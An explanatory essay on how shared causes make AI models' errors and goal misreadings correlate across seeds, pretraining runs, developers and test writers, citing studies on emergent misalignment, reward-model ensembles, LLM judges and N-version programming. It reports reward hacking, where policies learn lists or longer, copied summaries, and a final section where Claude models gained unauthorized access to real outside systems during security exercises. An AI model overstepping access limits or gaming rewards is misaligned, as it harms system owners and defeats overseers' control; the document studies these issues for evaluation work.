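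Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how reliably fine-tuning on insecure code produces emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned 12 open models from four families on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, with two seeds each. The models completed each of 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the version trained on secure code.

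Two of the 12 models met this standard on both seeds, and each had more than 200 billion weights. Three met it on one seed, and seven met it on neither.

| Model | Loss of alignment, first seed | Loss of alignment, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
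| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The three inconsistent models lost some alignment on both seeds, so the seed changed the size of the effect more clearly than its direction. The second seed had the larger effect in all five models. If the seeds were interchangeable, the same seed would have the larger effect in all five about one time in 16. The pattern may be chance, or the second seed may have put the training examples in an order that favoured the broader reading.

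Two seeds are very few for judging consistency, because the same model could give different results by chance. If a model became misaligned under 70% of seeds, a two-seed test would detect misalignment on both seeds 49% of the time, on one 42% of the time and on neither 9% of the time.

The training data also mattered a great deal. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became significantly misaligned on the same test. This result is less clearly a misreading, because advice that endangers patients is close to what some of the test questions measure.

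Models fine-tuned with different seeds may also become misaligned through the same internal mechanism. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, with three seeds for each dataset. They then looked for features, or patterns of internal activity, that had become more active, and found one that was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this feature, which they called the toxic persona, caused misalignment in the original GPT-4o, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

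They found the feature with a tool trained on GPT-4o's activity on pretraining data, so it was probably there before fine-tuning. If so, every fine-tuning seed starts with the same harmful character available. In related work, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be after fine-tuning from its internal activity on the test questions beforehand. They also tried different learning schedules to look for a better-aligned model that fitted the narrow task equally well, but found no strong examples.

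Seeds can also agree because every run shares an unintended feature of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to remove emergent misalignment almost at once, but most of this apparent effect came from a difference in the length of the responses. When the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, the models could again become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. Retraining with new seeds would have kept reproducing the apparent effect, because every run would have used the same responses.

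Training large models from scratch with many seeds would give more variation, though perhaps less than hoped. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-word predictions differ between models trained from different seeds. The predictions converged early in training, then diverged, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never did. Two large models may therefore agree on ordinary text simply because both have learned it well, so their agreement is weak evidence of how they behave on separating inputs.

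### What unanimous seeds show

Suppose that a developer trains $n$ models with randomly chosen seeds, tests them all on a separating input, and finds that they all behave the same way. Let $q$ be the dissent rate, the share of all possible seeds that would give a model that behaves differently. The probability of seeing no dissent in $n$ runs is $(1-q)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

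$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For five seeds this gives $1 - 0.05^{0.2} \approx 0.45$. Above about 30 seeds, $3/n$ is a good approximation.

| Seeds, all in agreement | Highest dissent rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

These limits are high for the numbers of seeds people actually use. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used three, and notes that comparisons across seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. Even if three seeds all gave the same result, more than half of all seeds could still give a different one. The seven models that showed no emergent misalignment on either of two seeds could each become misaligned under as many as 78% of seeds.

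The formula also gives how many seeds a developer needs to find a rare behaviour. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one dissenter, the developer needs 29 seeds if the dissent rate is 10%, 299 if it is 1%, and about 1,530 if it is 1 in 512.

A low rate of disagreement with the majority is reassuring only if the majority has the right reading of the goal. If a hundred CoinRun agents all collect a coin placed well off the direct route, at most about 3% of seeds would give an agent that misses it. If all hundred run past the coin, the same limit applies to seeds that would give an agent that collects it.

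The developer also has to count every run. Discarding low-scoring runs before the comparison can remove the ones that disagree, and trying new seeds until five runs agree makes the limit meaningless.

The limit also applies only to the training recipe that produced the models. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, for example, the simplified network learns the strongest components first under ordinary gradient descent, but learns all of them at the same time under spectral gradient descent, an idealized version of the optimizer Muon. Even if a hundred runs with ordinary gradient descent all learned the same rule, that would not show which rule a network trained with spectral gradient descent would learn.

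For fine-tuned models, the pretrained weights are part of the recipe. A hundred fine-tuning seeds put an upper limit of 3% on the dissent rate among models fine-tuned from those weights, but they represent only one pretraining run, for which the limit is 95%. Of the 278 pretraining runs by Yang and Park, only 15 led to accuracy of 30% or more on the mixed questions. A developer who picked five of the 278 runs at random would miss all 15 about three times in four, and might conclude that networks of this kind couldn't do the task. The same limit applies to reward models unless their developers vary the pretraining seed as well as the fine-tuning seed.

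## Changing the pretraining run, the method or the developer

Changing the fine-tuning seed may not remove an error that comes from the pretrained weights. Repeating the pretraining is the smallest change that might. A developer can also change the network design, the training method or the data. A tester who can't train models can compare models from different companies.

### Five pretraining runs

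Developers train language models to produce whatever a reward model scores highly, so errors in the reward model matter. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how well an ensemble of reward models protects against such errors. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion weights. The runs at each size used the same corpus and differed only in the seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model with five more seeds, giving 25 reward models for every size and task. The tasks were to judge summaries of Reddit posts, answers from a helpful assistant, and whether a summary was consistent with its source.

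The 25 models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. Among the largest ones for Reddit summaries, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when choosing the best of 16 candidate outputs, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners more than half the time, both for Reddit summaries and for assistant answers. Reward models also gave a winner higher scores when the model that picked it came from their own pretraining run. Models from the same run apparently share some of the errors that made the output look good.

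The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models. A pretraining ensemble had one reward model from each pretraining run. A fine-tuning ensemble had five fine-tuning seeds of a single run. A language model wrote several summaries of each post, and the ensemble picked the one with the highest average score. A larger reward model then compared that summary with one the language model had written without any selection. At the largest size, the picked summary won 90% of the time with a pretraining ensemble, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% with a single reward model. Adding new fine-tuning seeds therefore removed about a seventh of the single model's lost comparisons, and adding new pretraining seeds removed about a third.

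The larger reward model was trained on the same human preferences as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. When a separate language model judged instead, the pretraining ensemble still did best on Reddit summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on assistant answers.

### Flaws that the ensembles rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train language models against the pretraining ensembles, and the outputs changed in some odd ways. In the preference data for the assistant, about 8% of answers were lists, and lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. After training, roughly half of the assistant's answers were lists. Three of the five reward models also caused this increase when used alone, and averaging in the other two did not prevent it.

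On the other tasks, every member of the ensemble led to the same kind of flaw. Summaries of Reddit posts became about twice as long and copied much more of the original. Language models trained to write factually consistent summaries wrote shorter ones and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes.

An ensemble's members tend to disagree about borderline cases like those in their training data, but they can all be confidently wrong about cases far outside it. Suppose that people slightly prefer three-sentence summaries to one-sentence ones, and that five reward models learn to add between 0.9 and 1.1 points for each extra sentence. This does little harm when summaries have one to three sentences, but reinforcement learning optimizes for high scores and may produce a summary of ten. The five models then score it between 8.1 and 9.9 points above a one-sentence summary, although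 readers may like it less. If they do, every model overrates it by more than eight points, even though the models' scores differ by less than two.

Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average score, but how they combined the scores generally made little difference. In the example, the penalty would be small because the five models nearly agree.

### What a reward model inherits from its base model

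T5 is small by current standards, and a new seed leaves its corpus and design unchanged. Later studies compared reward models built on different pretrained (base) models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Each reward model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model had scored forms of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one had scored forms of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

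The pattern held across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on the two base models with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stayed open. More preference data narrowed it further, and about 100,000 comparisons were enough to remove most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both with that much data.

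The difference was already there in the pretrained models. To show this, the researchers used the fact that reward training shifts a model's probabilities towards highly rewarded answers. One can therefore treat the difference between any two models as the reward that would turn one into the other. If $\pi_G(y \mid x)$ and $\pi_L(y \mid x)$ are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give to answer $y$ to question $x$, the implied reward is

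$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_L(y \mid x)}{\pi_G(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $\beta$ is a scaling factor and $c(x)$ does not depend on the answer. The researchers gave less weight to words that neither model was likely to use. For one pair of small models, "Freedom" then had the highest implied reward, while "Love" was at the bottom apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that they compared, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion weights.

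*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related effect. Whichever preference data they were trained on, reward models ranked text from their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models did.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* describes a similar experiment on cognitive biases, such as choosing differently when the same facts are framed differently. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretrained origin had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a clustering score that runs from −1 to 1, grouping the models by origin scored 0.104 and grouping them by data scored 0.028, so even the grouping by origin was loose.

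A tester can use such comparisons to trace where a preference comes from. If two reward models learned from the same human judgements but one ranks "Love" first and the other "Freedom", the judgements alone can't explain the difference. The comparison doesn't show which ranking is closer to what people want, and it would miss any preference that both base models share.

### Image models trained in increasingly different ways

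In 2021, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared the effects of smaller and larger changes in training. They collected 82 image classifiers and paired them with ResNet-50, a standard model trained on the labelled photographs of the ImageNet collection. The other model in a pair could differ from it in five ways:

- new starting weights
- different training settings, such as the learning rate
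- a different network design
- a different training objective, such as recognizing two altered versions of one image
- a different and usually much larger dataset

For each pair of models, they measured the share of test images that exactly one of the two classified correctly. This share grew as the models' training differed more, from new starting weights to new datasets. For this comparison they used only models with accuracies between 74% and 78%, so the pattern did not come from pairing good models with bad ones.

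Combining two models also helped more when their training had differed more. ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.5% and ALIGN, which learned from images and text on the web, had 75.5%, but together they reached 83.4%. CLIP, another model trained on images and text, did better than ResNet-50 on images of human-made objects and worse on images of nature.

The study can't fully separate the effects of the five changes. Only two of the models differed in their objective alone, and the models whose errors differed most from those of ResNet-50 tended to have both a new objective and a new dataset. A new network design often needs new training settings too. Still, earlier researchers had found that accurate image models made much the same mistakes, and this study suggests that this was partly because most of those models had learned from the same photographs in similar ways.

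### Language models from different developers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested whether language models from rival companies make the same mistakes, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and the other with 71. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong, so that shared correct answers would not be treated as a sign of shared error.

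On the smaller leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would agree a third of the time, but the models agreed 60% of the time on average. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, random choices would agree 12.7% of the time and the models agreed 42.3% of the time. Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than random choices would.

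The researchers then estimated the effect of each shared characteristic with the others held constant. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On the smaller one, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and two models of average accuracy from different developers would still agree on about 60% of their joint errors. More accurate models also agreed more, particularly when both were accurate. Most of the agreement above chance therefore remained even when the models came from different developers.

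Such agreement distorts the results when one model grades another. Suppose that the grader marks an answer correct whenever it matches its own. Compared with the true accuracy, the graded accuracy is then too high by

$$P(\text{both wrong, same answer}) - P(\text{model right, grader wrong}).$$

For example, if a model and its grader give the same wrong answer on 9% of questions, and the model is right on another 5% that the grader gets wrong, the grader overrates the model by four percentage points. The researchers found that graders generally overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones.

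Newer models show the same weak effect of changing the developer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the correlation between models' errors on a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. The correlation averaged 0.40 for models from the same developer and 0.38 for models from different developers. On an easier mix of questions, the figures were 0.53 and 0.46. Repeated answers from a single model had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between six models of similar accuracy. Combining three different models of similar accuracy was better than combining three answers from the best one, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Switching to another model therefore changes the errors a good deal, but it matters much less whether that model comes from another developer.

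Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had frontier models (the most capable available) judge which of two responses was better. On one dataset, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 agreed with the reference labels 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Across all six frontier models, the average correlation between errors was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models.

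Frontier models shared far fewer errors with small open models, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to the six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the vote of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The small models made more errors of their own, and some of those errors made the majority vote wrong.

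Newer models also seem to agree with each other more. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that agreement between two models, beyond a baseline, rose from 0.056 for models from 2024 to 0.178 for models from 2026. The newer models in that sample were also more often large and closed, so the rise may not be due to their age. Agreement with human readers rose by a similar factor, so the models may be converging partly on better answers.

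### When every model fails at once

The correlation between two models does not measure how often a whole group fails together. Chen gave 67 models from 21 developers a set of mathematics problems, and every model answered 330 of them. All the models were wrong on 17 of those 330 problems (5.2%). Neither a vote among the models nor a system that picks one model for each problem could have got those 17 right.

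Chen compared this rate with the rate expected from the correlations between pairs of models. The calculation assumes that each model has a hidden score on each problem and fails when the score is below a threshold. It also assumes that the scores follow a joint normal distribution, with correlations chosen to match how often each pair of models fails together. All 67 models would then fail together on 2.3% of the problems, less than half the observed rate.

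The estimate is rough because there are only 17 such problems. The 95% confidence interval for the observed rate is 3.0% to 8.1%. In a simpler calculation that used one average correlation for all pairs, the observed rate was about 2.5 times the predicted rate, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4.

More data on pairs would not fix the prediction, because different rates of joint failure can produce exactly the same pairwise results. Chen proves this with three models, each of which is wrong half the time:

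| Which models are wrong | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0% |
| Exactly one, each equally often | 0% | 75% |
| Exactly two, each pair equally often | 75% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 25% |

In both cases, any two of the models are wrong together on 25% of the questions, as if their errors were independent. A tester who measured only pairs could not tell that all three models fail together on 25% of the questions in the second case and never in the first.

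Chen suggests that some questions have a common cause that makes every model fail. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of the questions defeats all the models, and that on the rest each model fails independently with probability $\alpha$. Then $m$ models all fail with probability

$$\beta(m) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\alpha^m.$$

With $\pi = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, two models fail together on 8.8% of the questions, and ten fail together on almost exactly 5%. Adding more models never brings the rate below 5%, whereas the normal model fitted to pairs predicts a rate that keeps falling towards zero. This fits Chen's finding that, in smaller groups drawn from the 67 models, the gap between the observed and predicted rates widened as the groups grew.

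### Hard questions, wrong labels and answer formats

Models may fail the same question because they share a misconception, but also because the question is hard for anyone, the answer key is wrong, or the test format produces agreement.

Eckhardt and Lee showed that failures of separately written programs can be correlated just because some inputs are harder than others. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty using the error rates of the small open models. The average correlation between frontier models hardly changed on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation for the correlation, though the questions that are hard for a small model are not always the ones that are hard for a frontier model.

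Hard questions explain why models are wrong together, but models usually choose the same wrong answer only when a question has an attractive wrong option. Tieman and Markou accounted for such options in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match. Pairs shared more failures than this baseline predicted, even when the two models' writing had little in common. But the baseline assumes that each model is equally likely to be wrong on every question, so hard questions could still explain part of the excess.

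Ding used a different baseline for GPT-4.1 and several Claude models, shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions. This preserves any preference for certain answer letters, which Ali found to be a source of false agreement in other models. The models still appeared to share some confident wrong answers. On six of the 46 questions, all four models in the study were wrong, but the numbers were small, and at least one comparison was not statistically significant.

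Wrong labels look like errors that all the models share, and they inflate the correlation between errors more when the models are accurate. Suppose 5% of the labels in a set of two-way comparisons are wrong, and each judge also makes independent mistakes on 3.3% of the comparisons. The judges would then appear about 92% accurate, and the correlation between their apparent errors would be 0.56. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 have almost exactly these figures, although the judges in this example share no errors. If the judges instead appeared 66% accurate, as the small open models did, the same wrong labels would produce a correlation of only 0.03.

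Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, and the average correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they report this test for the small open models, where one would expect little effect. Wrong labels are less likely to explain their result on a second dataset, where the same three frontier models agreed with the labels only 71% of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Wrong labels alone could produce that result only if about a quarter of the labels were wrong.

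The same problem affects the 17 mathematics problems on which all of Chen's models failed. Chen regraded the answers after finding that an earlier program had misread long answers, but does not report checking the answer key for those 17. If nine of the 17 had a wrong key or a correct answer that the program didn't recognize, the true rate would be 2.4%. The predicted rate would fall too, because the same mistakes raise the correlations between pairs of models.

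Chen's results on programming are less open to this objection because he kept only problems for which a known correct program passed the tests. All 18 models still failed on the same 5 of the 63 problems (7.9%, with a 95% interval from 2.6% to 17.6%).

The answer format can also hide shared ignorance. Chen tested 52 models on 130 graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions and found none that every model got wrong. But if 52 models know nothing about a question and guess independently among four options, the chance that they all miss is less than one in a million. When Chen removed the options and asked 18 models to write their own answers, all of them were wrong on 10 of 79 questions. A panel of five language models graded the answers. The count rose to 19 when the panel had to agree unanimously to mark an answer correct, and fell to 3 when one vote was enough.

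Sometimes the measure of error creates the correlation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so Spiro concluded that the three models work almost like one forecaster.

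However, the same outcome enters both errors. Suppose that half the events happen and that two forecasters know nothing about them. Each gives a forecast of 50% plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome has a variance of 0.25, so the correlation between their errors is

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.86,$$

although the forecasters share no information or bias. A better sign of a common error is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. These models are also about two years old.

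*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision models from two vendors and found that the two kinds of judge tended to be wrong in the same places. The judges may have read the grading rules too literally, learned similar habits in training, or been reluctant to give top marks. The human graders may also have followed unwritten conventions or disagreed among themselves. Several of these causes may operate together, and the data could not separate them.

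### How much the shared corpus explains

Large language models learn from much of the same public text, so the corpus is an obvious possible cause when they share an error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports a correlation of 0.87 between human forecasters' biases and those of the models across five topics before the release of ChatGPT, which is some indirect evidence that the models picked up human biases from their training text. But a correlation over five topics is weak evidence, and for questions resolved after the release the correlation was −0.28. Spiro also suggests similar fine-tuning and network designs as possible causes.

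*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) attributes shared errors more directly to the training corpus. Language models from four developers answered yes-or-no questions about ten features of 300 writing systems. On 172 questions, all four were wrong, and the models also tended to err in the same direction. Shared training text about writing systems could well produce this pattern, but the study did not vary that text, so it can't rule out other causes.

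A controlled test needs models that differ in their corpus and little else. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to models pretrained on 25 different corpora. The models' patterns of refusal had a correlation of 0.98 when only the fine-tuning seed differed, 0.81 when the pretraining seed differed, and 0.78 when the corpus differed as well. Changing the corpus therefore added little to the effect of a new pretraining run. The remaining correlation of 0.78 must come from something all the models shared, such as the safety training, the network design, text that appeared in many of the corpora, or requests that are harder for any model to recognize as harmful.

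This seems to conflict with the image study, in which new datasets had the largest effect, but the datasets in that study differed more from one another. A new dataset there could mean learning from captions on the web instead of labels on photographs, often with a new objective as well. The 25 corpora were all text, and the models all learned from them by predicting the next word. Switching between language models from rival companies is closer to the smaller changes in the image study, because these models usually have similar designs, learn to predict the next word in overlapping collections of web text, and go through similar fine-tuning.

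The studies also measured different things. Suppose two models each get 25 out of 100 questions wrong, with only five of those questions in common. Exactly one model is right on 40 questions, so they would count as very different by the image study's measure. If they give the same wrong answer to all five shared questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* would count 100% agreement. The models would work well together in a vote, but their agreement would give the tester no warning on those five questions.

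### From errors to goals

Most of this evidence concerns wrong answers to questions about facts, mathematics or the quality of a text, and a model may give a wrong answer only because it lacks knowledge or skill. The figure of 5.2% for mathematics problems therefore doesn't show that all the models share a misreading of 5% of their instructions. The models might share more errors about goals than about facts, because they are all neural networks with a bias towards simple rules. They might also share fewer, because each company chooses its own fine-tuning data and rules for how a model should behave.

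The evidence from the reward models bears more directly on goals. People wanted a helpful assistant, but training against the reward models produced one that was good at writing lists. Changing the pretraining seed did not reliably remove that proxy goal. The preference for "Freedom" or "Love" also concerns values, but it appeared in the reward models' scores for single words. Those scores don't show how a trained model would act when the two values conflict.

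Experiments that directly test goals after a larger change in training have had mixed results. CoinRun agents trained with a different algorithm still ran past the coin. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, only some of the pretrained models became significantly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, but all of them did after fine-tuning on reckless medical advice.

A tester who compares models from several developers therefore still needs separating inputs and an external anchor, such as a careful human check of what the designers wanted in each case. If the models all behave the same way, the number of developers is a poor guide to how strong the evidence is.

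## Changing the people and models that write the tests

A tester has to decide what the designers wanted before writing a separating input or an answer key. A tester who gets this wrong can carry the mistake into every prompt, input and grading rule, and it will then affect the results for every model tested, even if the models come from ten different developers.

The mistake often starts in a specification that the tester and the model share. Suppose an invoice program must take 10% off orders above £100, but the specification leaves unclear whether delivery counts towards the £100. If the coding agent and the tester both wrongly assume that it does, the program passes every test. A second tester working from the same specification may notice the problem, but only if they happen to read the discount rule differently.

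Testers also tend to vary the factors they already suspect. Listing rival goals helps, but one person's list leaves out whatever goals that person overlooks.

A team may also put every new test into an existing format, such as a fictional company with invented emails. If a model behaves differently in that format than in real work, all the results will contain the same error, even if the stories vary.

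### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers have measured how much protection separate authors provide. In N-version programming, separately written programs vote, and predictions of its reliability usually assumed that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption in the missile-launch experiment that Bishop later reviewed. Eckhardt and Lee had questioned it on theoretical grounds shortly before.

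Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it. The program had to check simulated radar echoes against 15 conditions, many of them geometrical, and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson had already corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment had exposed. Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that this screening would not remove the same fault from all of them.

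Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Individually, the students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of the inputs. But 1,255 of the inputs made at least two programs fail, and two of those inputs made eight fail.

Some joint failures would occur even if the programs failed independently. If program $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, the probability that two or more fail on the same input is then

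$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j).$$

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities of no failure and of exactly one. For the observed failure rates, the expected number of joint failures in a million inputs is about 127, according to Shape of Code (2026), a blog on software engineering. With $n$ inputs and $K$ observed joint failures, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{K - nP}{\sqrt{nP(1-P)}} \approx \frac{1255 - 127}{\sqrt{127}} \approx 100.$$

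Any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at 99% confidence.

Programs written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they probably would not have had even one failing input in common.

The experiment could not detect a fault that all 27 programs shared with the reference program. Knight and Leveson thought such a fault very unlikely, and it would only have strengthened their case against independence. But it would matter to anyone checking whether a particular program was correct.

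### Shared misunderstandings and hard inputs

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of these faults involved more than one program. Some programmers made the same logical error. For example, four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but the programs used limited precision, and near 0° or 180° the cosine hardly changes when the angle does. More than one programmer also forgot one of the two angles, 0° and 180°, at which three points lie on a straight line.

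Programs with the same error don't always fail on the same inputs. The cosine error caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. The straight-line error made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. A count of joint failures can therefore understate how many authors share a misunderstanding.

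Programs can also fail together because of different errors. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures back to the code and found that certain special cases caused trouble in various parts of the solution, so programmers who had made apparently unrelated mistakes failed on the same inputs. This is closer to Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, in which some inputs are harder than others.

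A tester needs to know which of these causes produced the error, because the remedy depends on the cause. A reviewer with different training is a good remedy for a shared misunderstanding, since someone who knows numerical analysis could have pointed out the cosine error. If an input is hard for everyone, that reviewer may fail on it too, and checking the answer by a different method is more likely to help.

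### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults, and they criticized the use of students, the 200 acceptance tests and the absence of a prescribed development method. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average. Programs in one of the critics' experiments had failed on an average of 27%, although those inputs may have been chosen for their difficulty. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, a student with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a program by a student with none.

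The critics also pointed to their own flight-control experiment, in which identical faults were rare. They found one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance and another among the 11 they found later. Knight and Leveson replied that the critics had counted faults, but independence concerns failures, and different faults can cause failures on the same input. The experiment's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, so the programs had less room to differ. A team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, also rejected the hypothesis of independence when it tested 20 programs.

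*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* partly supports the critics. It describes 20 programs with 61 distinct faults, seven of which were shared by several programs. Most of the shared faults were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them. But the only two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. Careful testing can therefore remove many shared faults, but it is less likely to find those that come from a document the testers also rely on. Knight and Leveson similarly say that people who construct test data are likely to make the same errors as the programmers.

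Experiments also cannot easily establish that the programs in a very reliable system fail independently. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider three programs that each fail once in a million runs. If they fail independently, at least two fail together about three times in a trillion runs. If all three fail on the same inputs, the rate is one in a million, over 300,000 times higher. To rule that out, a tester would have to measure joint failures directly, which takes as much testing as measuring the reliability of the whole system.

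### The same specification given to coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents. They used 69 combinations of agent system, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. On 429 of a million random inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

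More than half of the programs never failed, and most of the others had faults in the same two conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them when they form a long, flat triangle. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

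Ron and colleagues also found an ambiguity that the earlier corrections had left in the specification. A program can measure a certain angle in two ways, which give the same result in exact arithmetic but can differ when precision is limited. Some programs written by Google's Gemini used one way and the reference program used the other. The disagreements counted as Gemini's failures, although the reference program also depended on how its author read the specification.

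Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one program accounted for 10,469 failures, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173, so much of the benefit came from outvoting that program. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, presumably because at least two of their members had the circle error. Adding authors seems to protect better against one careless author than against a shared misunderstanding.

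### Test prompts that were wrong about the internet

A false statement in a test can mislead several models in similar ways. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security exercises. One outside company built all the exercises. Every prompt presented a fictional scenario and told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left that access on. None of the prompts said which systems were in scope.

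| Model | How it read the real systems |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet |
| Internal research model | Parts of a sealed replica of the internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company whose systems belonged to the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines that belonged to the exercise |

The models gave different explanations, but all of them treated the systems as fair targets. Repeating the exercises would not have revealed the mistake. Opus 4.7 attempted its exercise four times and mistook the same real company for its fictional target each time. Anthropic replayed the part in which the research model considered whether the internet was real, and in 75% of the replays the model concluded that the internet was simulated.

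The false statement and the missing limits probably contributed to all four incidents. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the latest message and in 40% if it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped immediately. Opus 4.7 left the real company alone once it received a note that access was prohibited.

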